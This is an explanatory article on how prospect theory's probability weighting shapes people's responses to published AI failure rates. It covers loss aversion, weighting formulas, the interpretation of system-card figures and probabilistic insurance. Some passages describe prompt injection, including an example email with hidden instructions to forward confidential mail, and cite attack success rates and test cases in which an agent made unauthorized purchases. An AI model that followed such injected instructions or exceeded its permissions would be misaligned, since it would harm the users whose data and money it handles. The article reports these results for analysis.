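# How people respond to stated failure probabilities of AI services: prospect theory's probability weighting and its limits

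## Failure probabilities, expected loss and the basics of prospect theory

A stated failure probability is a published figure for how often an AI service fails, given either directly ("1 task in 100") or as a success rate ("99% success"). Developers now publish such figures, and many of the failure rates are small. Prospect theory, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky set out in 1979 and revised in 1992, describes how people choose between risky options when they know the odds. It predicts that people will give a small chance of failure more weight in their choices than its size warrants. The evidence for the theory comes mostly from gambles over money, so it may not show how people respond to the failure rates of AI services.

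### Expected loss

Suppose the owner of a small shop is deciding whether to let an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks with little supervision, place orders with suppliers on its own. The developer says the agent fails in 1 of 100 tasks. Each failure is a wrong order that costs $200 to undo.

The expected loss is the probability of a failure multiplied by what the failure costs, here 0.01 × $200 = $2 per order. Over 1,000 orders the owner should see about ten failures and lose about $2,000, or $2 an order. Suppose an employee offers to check each order for $3 and would catch every mistake. An owner who goes by expected loss would turn the offer down, because it costs $3 to avoid a loss that averages $2. At $1.50 the same owner would accept.

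Expected loss is a good benchmark because it can be calculated from only two numbers and is roughly what a person who repeats the choice many times will pay on average. Expected utility, the older standard theory of rational choice, also allows for people minding a large loss more than in proportion to its size, since the last dollars of someone's savings matter more than the first. But when the stake is small compared with what the person owns, expected utility gives almost the same answer as expected loss. So if the owner pays $3 for the check, neither theory explains it well, and prospect theory tries to account for the extra dollar.

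Paying more than the expected loss to avoid a failure can be reasonable. A 1 in 10,000 chance of a failure that costs $20,000 has an expected loss of $2, but an owner who would go bankrupt from a $20,000 bill has a good reason to pay more than $2 to avoid that risk.

### The parts of prospect theory

*Advances in Prospect Theory* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1992) tested the shop owner's exact risk, a 1% chance of losing $200. In the study, 25 graduate students chose between a gamble and each of seven sure amounts, typically with the gamble's expected value on the screen. A second, finer list narrowed down the sure amount that each student found as good, or as bad, as the gamble. The median student treated the 1% chance of losing $200 like a sure loss of $3, a dollar more than the expected loss. Poor arithmetic is an unlikely explanation for the difference, since the screen showed the expected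 value. However, the students earned a flat $25 and lost no money of their own, and the figures are rough. For a 1% chance of losing $400, the median was $14, which is 3.5 times the expected loss, compared with 1.5 times for the $200 gamble.

Prospect theory explains such answers with a reference point, a value function and decision weights.

The reference point is the state from which a person counts outcomes as gains or losses. For the shop owner, it is probably the state of the accounts before the agent starts work, which makes a wrong order a loss. An owner whose last assistant got three orders in 100 wrong may count from that record instead, which makes the agent an improvement. The choice of reference point can considerably change how much a person will pay to remove a risk. A person who holds $200 and has a 1% chance of losing it faces the same possible outcomes as a person with a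 99% chance of winning $200. Yet the median student valued the 99% chance at $188, in effect giving up $12 to remove the risk. When the same risk was counted as a possible loss, the median student would pay only $3 to remove it.

The value function converts gains and losses into how much they matter to the person. Tversky and Kahneman fitted it to each student's choices, and the median estimates give

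- v(x) = x^0.88 for a gain of x dollars
- v(−x) = −2.25 · x^0.88 for a loss of x dollars

The exponent of 0.88 means that each further dollar matters a little less than the one before, so a $200 loss counts about 1.84 times as much as a $100 loss. The factor of 2.25 expresses loss aversion, the tendency for a loss to count more than a gain of the same size. It fits the students' answers about even bets, where the median student wanted a 50% chance of winning $202 to accept a 50% chance of losing $100.

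Later estimates of loss aversion vary enough to change the shop owner's decision. *Meta-analysis of Empirical Estimates of Loss Aversion* (Brown, Imai and colleagues, 2024) pooled 607 estimates from 150 articles and found a mean of 1.955. *Mimicry without understanding* (2026), a paper on decision biases in language models, cites two lower estimates. Walasek, Mullett and Stewart found 1.31 across 17 studies. Yechiam and Zeif reanalyzed Brown and colleagues' data, using only gambles with gains and losses of equal size presented in no particular order, and found 1.07, which is almost no loss aversion.

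Suppose the agent saves the owner $4 of work on each order, and the owner departs from the benchmark only through loss aversion. With a loss-aversion coefficient of 2.25, the expected loss of $2 counts as $4.50, so the owner refuses the agent. With a coefficient of 1.955, it counts as $3.91, and the owner barely accepts. With a coefficient of 1.07, it counts as $2.14, and the owner readily accepts.

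Loss aversion does not affect the choice between paying $3 for the check and risking a $200 loss, because both options are losses and the loss-aversion factor cancels. Researchers therefore cannot measure loss aversion from such choices. *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026), which fits prospect theory to the choices of AI models, notes that the factor can be estimated only from gambles that combine a possible gain with a possible loss.

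Something else must therefore produce the $3, and it cannot be the curve of the value function, which pulls the other way. If a 1% chance counted as exactly 1%, the exponent of 0.88 would make the risk of losing $200 feel like a sure loss of about $1.07. People would be too relaxed about rare failures. The missing piece is the decision weight, the influence a possible outcome has on a choice, which can differ from its probability. The weight that makes the two sides equal follows from

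weight × 200^0.88 = 3^0.88

and comes to about 0.025. The median student chose as though a 1% chance deserved a weight of 2.5%.

Researchers can't observe a decision weight directly, so they infer it from choices, and the result depends on the value function they assume. Imai, Nunnari and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-Analysis of Risk-Taking Propensities*, combined 812 estimates from 166 papers and found more curvature than the 1992 study did, equivalent to exponents of about 0.67 for gains and 0.71 for losses. With an exponent of 0.71, the weight implied by the same $3 rises to about 5%, while with a linear value function it falls to 1.5%. The weight is above 1% in all three cases, so the direction of the effect is more certain than its size. The probability weighting function, the curve that links every probability to its weight, has its own parameters.

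The 1979 version of the theory assigns these weights by transforming each probability separately. The 1992 version ranks the outcomes and transforms cumulative probabilities, so it can be applied to gambles with many outcomes. The difference does not matter for a task that either succeeds or fails with a fixed loss.

### The fourfold pattern

Together, the value function and the decision weights produce four typical attitudes to risk. A person who prefers a sure amount to a gamble with the same expected value is risk averse, and one who prefers the gamble is risk seeking. The dollar figures in the table are the median answers of the students in Tversky and Kahneman's study for gambles with $100 at stake.

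| | Gain | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| **Low probability** | Risk seeking: buying a lottery ticket. A 5% chance of winning $100 is worth $14 (expected value $5). | **A rare AI failure falls here.** Risk averse: insuring a phone. A 5% chance of losing $100 is as bad as a sure loss of $8 (expected loss $5). |
| **High probability** | Risk averse: settling a strong lawsuit for less than it would probably win. A 95% chance of winning $100 is worth $78 (expected value $95). | Risk seeking: fighting a lawsuit that is almost certainly lost. A 95% chance of losing $100 is as bad as a sure loss of $84 (expected loss $95). |

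The pattern in the top row was part of the reason for introducing decision weights. Barberis gives the standard illustration in *The Psychology of Tail Events*: people typically prefer a 1 in 1,000 chance of $5,000 to a sure $5, but would also rather pay $5 than face a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing $5,000. Expected utility theory has trouble explaining why the same person would buy both a lottery ticket and insurance, whereas giving extra weight to the rare outcome explains both purchases.

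In the 1992 experiment, 22 of the 25 students displayed all four attitudes. The other three mostly took the gamble when faced with a small chance of loss, which is the case that matters for AI failures. Across all 25 students, about 80% of the choices in that case were risk averse and 20% risk seeking, so responses to a rare loss varied even in a small and fairly uniform group.

Prospect theory has been tested on much larger samples than the 25 students from two Californian universities, who alone would be too few to support predictions about the users of AI services. *Replicating patterns of prospect theory for decision under risk* (2020) reran the original 1979 problems with 4,098 people in 19 countries. The results held for 94% of the items and for 12 of the 13 theoretical contrasts, though some effects were weaker than in the original.

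Imai and colleagues, whose papers cover about 52,000 people, also find the general shape that prospect theory describes, but they are much less confident about using its parameters to predict what a new study will find. Estimates differ widely between studies, most of the variation in how people respond to probabilities remains unexplained, and the best predictor of a result is how the experimenters asked the question. For instance, people appear less sensitive to probability when they choose from a list of sure amounts than when they choose between two options. Prospect theory doesn't explain this difference, because it implies that people's preferences should be the same however they are asked. A calculation that uses the 1992 figures to predict how many customers will reject an agent with a 1% failure rate is therefore little more than an illustration.

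### Overweighting and overestimation

People overweight an outcome when they know its probability but give it a decision weight above that probability. They overestimate an outcome when they believe it is more probable than it is. According to Barberis, people often mistake probability weighting for overestimation. Kahneman and Tversky told participants the probabilities in their experiments, so mistaken beliefs cannot explain the participants' choices.

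A person can both overestimate a small probability and overweight it. In an example from Barberis, an event has a true probability of 0.001, which the person does not know. The person first judges it to be 0.002, then gives it a weight above 0.002 when choosing.

Two shop owners who both pay $3 an order to have the agent's work checked illustrate why the difference matters. Ana has read several news stories about AI agents that went wrong and believes the agent fails in 3 of 100 tasks. On that belief, her expected loss is $6, more than the check costs. Ben knows that the rate is 1 in 100, which makes his expected loss $2, and pays anyway. If the developer now states the rate clearly, Ana has a reason to cancel the check, but Ben keeps his because he already knew the rate. A refund that covers the $200 might change his mind, because it removes the loss itself. Perhaps nobody should try to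 change it, though, since he may be willing to pay the extra dollar an order to stop thinking about the risk. Barberis writes that overestimation is a mistake, but that it is less clear that overweighting is one.

We cannot tell from behaviour alone which of the two is at work. Ana and Ben look identical in the employee's accounts. Economists have the same difficulty with people who choose insurance policies with low deductibles. These people may overweight the probability of an accident, or they may think an accident is more likely than it is, and reliable data on their beliefs are hard to get. A study that only records whether people use an AI service after reading its failure rate has the same problem, unless the researchers also ask what failure rate people believe.

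Some work on AI blurs the distinction. *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (2025) deals with calibrated models, whose predictions at 70% confidence come true about 70% of the time. It describes the weighting function as turning reported probabilities into "perceived probabilities", and proposes applying the inverse function to each number before displaying it, so that the weight people give to the altered number matches the original probability. This correction would be sensible if people misread probabilities, but if Ben reads them correctly and weights them unevenly, the display gives him a false belief to offset a preference. A 1% risk would appear on his screen as a smaller number, and he would have the wrong figure when comparing two agents or buying insurance.

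People can overestimate how often a rare event happens and still give it too little weight when they choose, as *The coexistence of overestimation and underweighting of rare events* (Barron and Yechiam, 2009) found in three laboratory experiments and a field study. The participants made decisions from experience, meaning they learned the probabilities from the outcomes they saw. The shop owner who reads "1 in 100" makes a decision from description, because the probability is stated. An owner who skips the documentation and tries the agent on 30 orders decides from experience, and at that failure rate has about a 74% chance of seeing no failures. People who learn the odds this way often give rare events too little weight, the opposite of what prospect theory predicts for stated odds.

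Sometimes people can't determine a probability from either a description or a trial. This uncertainty about the probability itself is called ambiguity, and it arises when, for example, a developer reports that an agent fails in "somewhere between 0.1% and 5%" of tasks. In Daniel Ellsberg's classic 1961 demonstration, people would rather bet on an urn with equal numbers of red and green balls than on one with unknown proportions. Tversky and Kahneman add that people often prefer a vague bet in a field they know well to a bet on a chance event with clear odds. This exception may apply to experienced users of an AI service.

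## What the failure rates published by AI developers measure

Developers seldom publish a failure rate per task, like the shop owner's one in 100. Most of the failure rates in their system cards, the reports on safety testing that accompany a new model, are per attack, per factual claim or per deliberately difficult test case. The owner would have to convert such a rate into failures per order before multiplying it by $200, and the information needed to do so often doesn't exist.

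### Failures per attack

Many published figures concern prompt injection, an attack in which someone hides instructions in a web page, email or other content so that an AI agent reading it will follow them. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, gives the example of an email that seems to come from a vendor but contains instructions, in white text the user can't see, to forward every email containing the word "confidential" to an outside address.

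In November 2025 Anthropic published attack success rates for its browser agent. An automated attacker, which tried and combined techniques known to work, had 100 attempts in each test environment. With improved safeguards, 1.4% of the attacks on the model Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded. Anthropic said that a rate of 1% "still represents meaningful risk".

This 1.4% looks much like the shop owner's 1%, but every case behind it was an attack, and most supplier websites are not attacking anyone. The rate the owner needs is

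failures per task = share of tasks that meet an attack × share of attacks that succeed

If one order in 1,000 leads the agent to a page with an attack on it, an attack succeeds on 0.001 × 0.014 of orders, or about one in 71,000. The one in 1,000 is invented, and the true share depends on where the agent goes and who wants to attack it, which a laboratory test can't measure. A business that a fraudster has singled out could face repeated attacks, and the chance that at least one succeeds may be far above 1.4%. The harm also differs, since an ordinary mistake produces a wrong order, whereas an attacker will look for the most profitable thing the agent can do.

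OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, reports the share of attacks that the model resists rather than the share that succeed. In its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), resistance to indirect prompt injection, where the attack arrives through third-party content, rose from 96.23% to 99.79%. The failure rate fell 18-fold, from 3.77% to 0.21%. Resistance to direct injection, where the user tries to override the instructions of the company running the service, reached 99.99%.

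In October 2026 OpenAI published results for GPT-6 Sol, another model in the same family. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports that it also scored 99.99% against direct attacks but 97.13% against indirect ones. The shop owner can ignore the higher score, because nobody in the shop is trying to trick the agent. Emails from suppliers are third-party content, so the relevant failure rate is 2.87%, which is still a rate per attack.

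### Difficult tests and ordinary use

A failure rate's reference class is the set of cases on which the developer measures it. Developers tend to choose hard cases because easy ones stop distinguishing between models. OpenAI retired two of its older injection tests for this reason and built several other tests around conversations that earlier models had handled badly.

OpenAI warns that error rates on these hard cases do not represent ordinary use. It gives this warning for its tests of harmful requests, conversations with users under 18, mental health and factual errors. It gives no such warning for its prompt injection scores, but the same reasoning applies, because an automated attacker wrote those test cases to make the model fail.

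OpenAI tested Astra with realistic email, sales and project management software, but deliberately made the instructions ambiguous and the permissions confusing. Astra made unauthorized transactions in 4.3% of the relevant cases, even with instructions to ask the user before any purchase. Because the test was deliberately confusing, the shop owner can't conclude from this rate that Astra would make 43 unauthorized purchases in 1,000 routine orders, though the realistic software might make that mistake especially tempting.

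Developers can estimate a rate for ordinary use. For OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), researchers took past ChatGPT conversations with an older model, had GPT-5.6 Sol rewrite the last reply, and used an automated grader to label the results. They forecast that about 8.6 of every 100,000 conversation turns would violate the company's harassment policy. To check the method, they simulated the older model's deployment and found that the typical estimate was off by a factor of 1.2. An error of that size would put the true harassment rate for GPT-5.6 Sol at around 7 to 10 per 100,000 turns.

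This is much closer to what a user wants to know. But the method covers only text conversations from people who let OpenAI use their data, and its automatic labels are less reliable for very rare behaviour. It also forecasts only what the model will write in a chat, which doesn't help an owner whose agent spends money.

### Errors per claim and per response

For factual errors, the failure rate depends heavily on whether the developer counts claims or whole responses. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) defines a claim-level rate, which is the percentage of factual claims that contain a minor or major error, and a response-level rate, which is the percentage of responses with at least one major error.

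Aigazine reports error rates per claim and per response for GPT-5.2 Thinking, a model from December 2025. About 0.8% of the model's claims were wrong, and 5.8% of its responses contained a major error. The second rate is about seven times the first because a response usually makes several claims, each of which can be wrong. If errors were independent and equally serious, these rates would imply about seven claims per response. Real responses may contain more claims than that, since the response-level rate leaves out minor errors and a single response may contain several errors.

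For a person who asks for a single delivery date, the claim-level rate is the relevant one. For someone who plans to publish a product guide written by the model, it is the response-level rate, and if the guide is long, its chance of failure is probably higher than that rate.

Both figures also depend on the grader, a language model that checks claims on the web. When OpenAI had people assess the same claims for GPT-5, they agreed with the grader 75% of the time. OpenAI examined the disagreements and concluded that the grader tended to find more real errors than the people did. Even so, 25% disagreement is a lot for an instrument that measures rates near 1%. Comparisons between models are somewhat more reliable than the rates, because the grader is likely to make similar mistakes on each model.

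Comparisons between error rates are unreliable when the rates come from different kinds of conversations. For Astra, OpenAI measured factual errors in conversations that users had flagged for such errors, and expected much higher rates than in normal use. Comparing such a rate with the 5.8% for GPT-5.2 would make Astra, the newer model, look worse than it is.

A success rate can mislead in another way, because subtracting it from 100% gives the failure rate only if the system always answers. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) compares two models on a set of short factual questions:

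| | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| **o4-mini** | 24% | 75% | 1% |
| **gpt-5-thinking-mini** | 22% | 26% | 52% |

A reader who saw only the accuracy figures would infer failure rates of 76% and 78% and prefer the older model, even though it gave nearly three times as many wrong answers. A wrong answer may cost the shop owner $200, while a refusal takes a few minutes if the owner can look up the answer.

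Google's figures have the same problem. Google DeepMind (2025) reported that Gemini 3 Pro scored 72.1% on SimpleQA Verified, a test of short factual questions, and 68.8% on its broader FACTS benchmark. The first score does not show how many of the remaining 27.9% of questions the model got wrong and how many it declined to answer. When Mashable asked Google why its system cards for Gemini lacked hallucination data, a spokesperson replied that improving factuality was an ongoing scientific effort.

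### Attempts, safeguards and consistency

Published rates for one model and one kind of failure can range from zero to more than three in four. The table shows indirect prompt injection results for three models. The results for GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra come from OpenAI's system cards, and those for Claude Opus 4.6 come from Anthropic's system card, as reported by VentureBeat. The 15-attempt tests use attacks collected by Gray Swan, a security company.

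| Model | What the test counted | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Known attacks through connected services such as email | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Stronger attacks through search and other tools | 9.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | At least one success in 15 attempts | 27.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Average over all queries from OpenAI's automated attacker | 0.21% |
| GPT-6 Astra | At least one success in 15 attempts | 8.5% |
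| Claude Opus 4.6 | Coding environment, 200 attempts | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, one attempt, no safeguards | 17.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, 200 attempts, no safeguards | 78.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, 200 attempts, with safeguards | 57.1% |

These numbers are all correct, but they apply to different uses. The 0% is somewhat reassuring for a company whose agent only edits code in a closed environment, while a company whose agent clicks through websites that persistent attackers can reach has reason to worry about the 57.1%.

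Safeguards outside the model can matter more than the model itself. In browser tests in November 2025, Anthropic found that 8.0% of attacks succeeded against Opus 4.5 alone, 7.6% with the original safeguards and 1.4% with the improved ones. The 1.4% rate applies to Anthropic's own browser extension, so 8.0% is the better starting estimate for a business that builds an agent on the bare model. Conversely, OpenAI runs many of its tests without the safeguards in its finished products, so the resulting rates may be too high for people who use those products.

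An average also doesn't show how consistently a system handles the same kind of task. Suppose an agent gets 97% of orders right on a single try. If its mistakes always fall on the same 3% of orders, it will get the other 97% right every time. If its mistakes fall at random, it will get a given order right five times in a row only about 86% of the time (0.97^5). The difference matters to an owner who places nearly the same order every morning, but the 97% figure alone doesn't show which case applies.

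### The chance of at least one failure

Someone who uses a service many times may care less about the failure rate than about the chance of ever seeing a failure. If each use fails with probability p, it succeeds with probability 1 − p. The chance that n uses in a row all succeed is (1 − p) multiplied by itself n times, so

chance of at least one failure = 1 − (1 − p)^n

| Number of uses | p = 1% | p = 0.1% |
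|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.6% | 1.0% |
| 100 | 63.4% | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 63.2% |

An owner who places 20 orders a week places about 1,000 a year. Even at a failure rate of 0.1%, that owner is more likely than not to get at least one wrong order during the year. People may therefore respond quite differently to the same published rate depending on whether they think about the next order or the coming year.

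The formula assumes that every use has the same probability of failure and that uses are independent, meaning that one failure makes the next neither more nor less likely. It can be far off when these assumptions don't hold, as the Opus 4.6 results show. If each attempt had an independent 17.8% chance of success, an attacker would have a 79% chance of succeeding at least once in eight attempts. In the test, the success rate was still only 78.6% after 200 attempts, probably because some scenarios were easy to break while others resisted almost every attempt.

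Ordinary failures can cluster too. Suppose the agent's 1% failure rate comes entirely from one supplier, whose order form it always misreads. In 1,000 orders, an owner who never buys from that supplier will see no failures, while one who buys only from that supplier will see 1,000. The formula doesn't describe either owner. When failures cluster, fewer customers see any, but those who do tend to see more of them.

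At a 1% failure rate and $200 per failure, the expected loss averaged over all customers is $2 an order whether or not failures are independent, although an individual owner's average loss can be anywhere from nothing to $200 an order. Failures that affect many users at once raise further problems for insurers and regulators.

### When a test finds no failures

A test with no failures doesn't show that the failure rate is zero, but it does limit how high the rate could plausibly be. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent tests is (1 − p)^n. The usual 95% upper limit is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

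(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the limit is approximately

p = 3/n

A shop owner who tries an AI agent on 30 orders and sees no failures can rule out failure rates above about 10%, in the sense that an agent with a higher rate would complete all 30 without a failure less than 5% of the time. The owner would need 300 orders without a failure to support a claim of "at most 1%", and 3,000 to support "at most 0.1%". Few small businesses will run a trial that long, which is a good reason to want the developer's figure.

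The rule also applies to developers' results. The Decoder reported that no attack on the browser agent of Claude Opus 5, a model from July 2026, succeeded in 129 test scenarios. If each scenario counts as one test, the upper limit on the failure rate is 3/129, or about 2.3%. An agent with a true failure rate of 1.4%, the rate for Opus 4.5, would pass all 129 tests about 16% of the time. The result is good news, but it can't by itself establish that Opus 5 has a lower failure rate than Opus 4.5.

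The limit holds only for cases like those in the test. In Gray Swan's more general injection test, attackers succeeded against the same Opus 5 model 2.0% of the time within 15 attempts. During difficult hacking exercises, Astra never attacked the forbidden targets that researchers had planted, but OpenAI writes that this does not establish that the model would respect every boundary elsewhere, and the company's broader tests did find failures. Running the planted-target test ten times as often would shrink 3/n but wouldn't show whether the model respects other boundaries.

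### Notices that give no probability

Most users of AI services never open a system card. They are more likely to see a general notice that the AI can make mistakes. Developers' public explanations are often just as general. For example, OpenAI writes that GPT-5 hallucinates less than earlier models but that hallucinations "still occur".

A general notice that an AI service can make mistakes is true whether the service fails once in 100,000 uses or every other time. It applies equally to o4-mini, which gave 75% wrong answers on the factual test, and gpt-5-thinking-mini, which gave 26%, so it can't help anyone choose between them or decide whether a $3 check is worth buying. But a general notice stays true when the model or the task changes, whereas a precise rate from the wrong reference class can mislead.

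The notice also makes prospect theory harder to apply. The theory predicts decision weights from a probability that the person knows, but a reader of "can make mistakes" has to guess one. The response may then reflect a mistaken belief or a dislike of ambiguity as much as overweighting. Ana believes that the agent fails in 3 of 100 tasks, and the notice contains nothing that would correct her.

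## How the weighting function treats a small chance of failure

Prospect theory converts a developer's stated failure rate into a decision weight using the probability weighting function, w(p). The curve starts at w(0) = 0 and ends at w(1) = 1. In between, it lies above the true probability for rare outcomes and below it for likely ones, so a 1% chance of failure gets a weight of several percent. Researchers use more than one formula for the curve, and these give similar weights for a 5% failure rate but very different weights for a rate of one in a million.

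### The 1992 formula

Tversky and Kahneman used the formula

w(p) = p^g / (p^g + (1 − p)^g)^(1/g)

The parameter g controls how much the curve bends. At g = 1, w(p) = p, so every weight equals its probability. As g falls below 1, the formula gives small probabilities more weight and large ones less. Tversky and Kahneman estimated g for each of their 25 students by nonlinear regression, which searches for the parameter values that best reproduce a person's answers. The median estimate was 0.61 for gains and 0.69 for losses. They chose this formula partly because it has only one parameter and still fits reasonably well for probabilities between 5% and 95%.

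Many published failure rates lie outside that range. The students priced 28 gambles over losses, of which only two involved a 1% chance and none a smaller one. Their median answers implied a weight of 0.025 for a 1% chance of losing $200 and 0.052 for a 1% chance of losing $400. The fitted curve gives a 1% chance a weight of 0.040. Individual answers were also noisy: when students priced the same gamble again in a later session, the correlation between the two sets of answers averaged only 0.55.

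The table applies the loss curve to the shop owner's $200 failure. The last column gives the sure loss that would feel as bad as the risk.

| Chance of failure | Decision weight | Weight ÷ chance | Expected loss | Equivalent sure loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.111 | 2.2 | $10.00 | $16.52 |
| 1% | 0.040 | 4.0 | $2.00 | $5.11 |
| 0.1% | 0.008 | 8.4 | $0.20 | $0.88 |

Rarer failures get less weight, but the weight shrinks more slowly than the probability, so the exaggeration grows. The formula's dollar figures are rough. It gives $5.11 for the 1% risk, while the students' median answer was $3.

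Tversky and Kahneman explain the shape by diminishing sensitivity, meaning that people notice a change in probability most near impossibility or certainty. In an example they cite from the economist Drazen Prelec, most people prefer a 2% chance of $20,000 to a 1% chance of $30,000, but the preference reverses when a 32% chance of $20,000 is added to both options. An extra percentage point therefore seems to matter more between 1% and 2% than between 33% and 34%. Researchers still dispute why people respond this way.

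The 1992 version of the theory applies the formula to cumulative probabilities because weighting each outcome separately can produce absurd predictions. Suppose an agent can fail in ten ways, each with a 1% chance, at costs of $200, $201 and so on up to $209. A second agent has a single 10% chance of a $210 loss, so it is clearly worse. If each outcome is weighted separately, the first agent's failures each get the weight for 1% and have a total weight of 0.40, while the second agent's failure has a weight of 0.17. The theory would predict that people choose the second agent. The cumulative version starts from the worst loss. The $209 loss gets w(1%) = 0.040, the $208 loss gets w(2%) − w(1%) = 0.023, and so on, until the ten weights add up to w(10%) = 0.17. With these weights, the theory predicts that people choose the first agent.

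### The Prelec and Gonzalez-Wu formulas

Prelec proposed a different curve:

w(p) = exp(−b · (−ln p)^a)

The parameter a measures sensitivity to probability. When it is below 1, people overweight small probabilities and respond too little to differences between moderate ones. The parameter b sets the height of the curve, and a larger b lowers every weight. Prelec suggested a = 0.65 and b = 1, values that agree with the 1992 data and some other studies.

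Richard Gonzalez and George Wu used a formula that also separates sensitivity from height:

w(p) = d · p^c / (d · p^c + (1 − p)^c)

Here c measures sensitivity, and a larger d raises the curve. For losses, a high d means pessimism. When p is near zero, the formula is close to d · p^c, so doubling d nearly doubles the weight of a rare failure.

Low sensitivity and pessimism can produce the same response to one failure rate but different responses to an improvement. A purely pessimistic owner (c = 1, d = 4) and an insensitive owner (c = 0.69, d = 1) both give a 1% failure rate a weight of about 0.04. If the developer cuts the rate to 0.1%, the pessimist's weight falls to 0.004, almost in proportion, while the insensitive owner's falls only to 0.008. A survey that asks about a single failure rate can't distinguish the two owners.

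In the meta-analysis by Imai and colleagues, about 35% of the estimates use the 1992 formula, 40% use one of Prelec's and 25% use the Gonzalez-Wu form. On the scale of the Gonzalez-Wu formula, the average sensitivity is 0.68 and the average height is 0.98. These values give a 1% chance a weight of 0.041, almost the same as the 0.040 that the 1992 loss curve gives. Prelec's formula, with his suggested values, gives 0.067.

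### Failure as a loss or success as a gain

The weight of a 1% failure rate also depends on whether a person sees failure as a loss or success as a gain. If the shop owner takes a correct order for granted, a wrong order is a loss, and the 1% chance gets a weight of 0.040.

Suppose instead that the owner counts each correct order as a gain of $200. The curve for gains then gives the 99% chance of success a weight of 0.912. A sure success would have a weight of 1, so the 1% chance of failure lowers the weight of success by 0.088, more than twice the 0.040 weight it gets when failure is counted as a loss. This is the certainty effect, the extra weight people give to a sure outcome over a nearly sure one.

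The students' answers support a smaller difference. Their median prices for a 99% chance of winning $200 or $400 imply that the 1% chance of not winning lowers the weight of success by about 0.05. That is twice the weight they gave a 1% chance of losing $200, but no more than the weight they gave a 1% chance of losing $400. So the formula probably exaggerates how much the description matters for small chances of failure.

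When the owner weighs possible savings against a possible failure, prospect theory multiplies the 0.040 by a loss-aversion coefficient. With the 1992 coefficient of 2.25, the result is 0.089, almost the same as the 0.088 for a missed gain. With the lowest of the later estimates, 1.07, it is 0.042. Prospect theory therefore doesn't settle whether "1% failure" or "99% success" will worry a customer more, because the answer depends on the reference point and on a coefficient that researchers still dispute.

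### What a lower failure rate is worth

An owner who judges by expected loss values every percentage-point cut in the failure rate equally. If each failure costs $200, cutting the rate from 2% to 1% saves an average of $2 per order, and so does cutting it from 1% to zero.

Prospect theory predicts that removing the last percentage point of failure is worth more than removing the one before it. With the loss curve, cutting the failure rate from 2% to 1% lowers the weight of failure by 0.023, while cutting it from 1% to zero lowers the weight by 0.040. In the owner's case, these reductions are worth $3.43 and $5.11. If the owner counts success as a gain, the gap is larger, because the weight of success rises by 0.041 when the failure rate goes from 2% to 1% and by 0.088 when it goes from 1% to zero.

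The formula also predicts how people respond to a large improvement that leaves some risk. Near zero, its denominator is close to 1, so

w(p) ≈ p^g

With g = 0.69, a tenfold cut in the failure rate reduces the weight only about fivefold. If a reader treated OpenAI's rates for indirect prompt injection as the chance of failure, the 18-fold cut from 3.77% to 0.21% would reduce the weight about sevenfold, from 0.093 to 0.014. With Prelec's curve, the weight would fall only threefold, from 0.115 to 0.038.

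On the 1992 curve, the weight drops by 0.079, more than twice the drop in probability, so the reader should be willing to pay more for the better model than the reduction in expected loss would justify. But the remaining 0.21% chance of failure still has a weight more than six times its size, so the reader may keep worrying about failures even after paying for the upgrade.

### Insurance that may not pay

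The closest well-studied product to an AI agent that occasionally fails is probabilistic insurance, which carries a small chance that the insurer won't pay a valid claim. In both cases, the customer pays for a service that usually works and has to decide how much a small chance of failure reduces its value.

Wakker, Thaler and Tversky (1997), in *Probabilistic Insurance*, asked 86 Stanford students to imagine owning a house that had a 1 in 200 chance of burning down each year and would cost $125,000 to replace. The median student would pay up to $700 a year for ordinary fire insurance. The students then considered a policy with a 1% chance that the company would refuse to pay after a fire. Under this policy, the company would draw a random two-digit number and refuse the claim if it matched the last two digits of the customer's social security number. The median student would pay up to $500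 a year for it.

On expected loss, a 1% chance of not being paid should take 1%, or $7, off the price. The students wanted $200 off. Other groups gave similar answers:

| Respondents | What they insured | Full cover | 1% chance of no payment | Discount |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 86 students | $125,000 house | $700 | $500 | 29% |
| The same students | $250,000 house | $1,300 | $900 | 31% |
| 144 students | Car | $100 | $70 | 30% |
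| 75 money managers | International investment | $1,000 | $750 | 25% |

Ordinary risk aversion can't explain discounts of this size. Wakker and colleagues tried 20 utility functions, some extremely risk averse, and the largest discount any of them produced was 1.4%. The uninsured loss is so improbable, at 1 in 20,000 a year, that even a strong dislike of large losses adds little to the discount.

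In a further survey, people objected much more to a small chance of getting nothing than to slightly smaller cover. Wakker and colleagues asked 57 MBA students to price two insurance policies. One always paid 99% of the claim, and the other had a 99% chance of paying the whole claim and a 1% chance of paying nothing. Both policies pay the same on average, but the median discount students wanted was 5% for the first and 50% for the second.

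These answers fit the prediction that people will pay a lot to keep certainty. The employee who offers to check the shop's orders for $3 sells something similar. If the employee would miss one wrong order in 100, the check loses 1% of its average value, or three cents, but discounts like those in the surveys would take 75 to 93 cents off the price.

Whether the weighting function predicts the size of the discount is less clear. The theory sets the discount roughly equal to the share of the fire's weight that belongs to fires the insurer won't pay for:

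discount ≈ w(chance of an unpaid fire) / w(chance of a fire)

For the house, this is w(0.00005)/w(0.005). Wakker and colleagues used Prelec's curve and got 23%, close to the surveys. The 1992 loss curve gives only about 4%. Prelec's curve gives 7% if people first imagine the fire and then weigh the 1% chance of no payment on its own. Wakker and colleagues rejected that method partly because 7% was too low to match the answers. Every version of the theory gets the direction right, since even 4% is well above 1%, but only Prelec's curve applied to the combined probabilities comes close to the observed size.

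People may also have answered as they did for reasons unrelated to probability weighting. An insurer that draws lots to decide which valid claims to pay sounds dishonest, and a customer might suspect that it would find other excuses not to pay. The surveys also used hypothetical losses. Wakker and colleagues defended this choice by arguing that researchers learn more from asking about large imagined losses than from imposing real losses of pennies.

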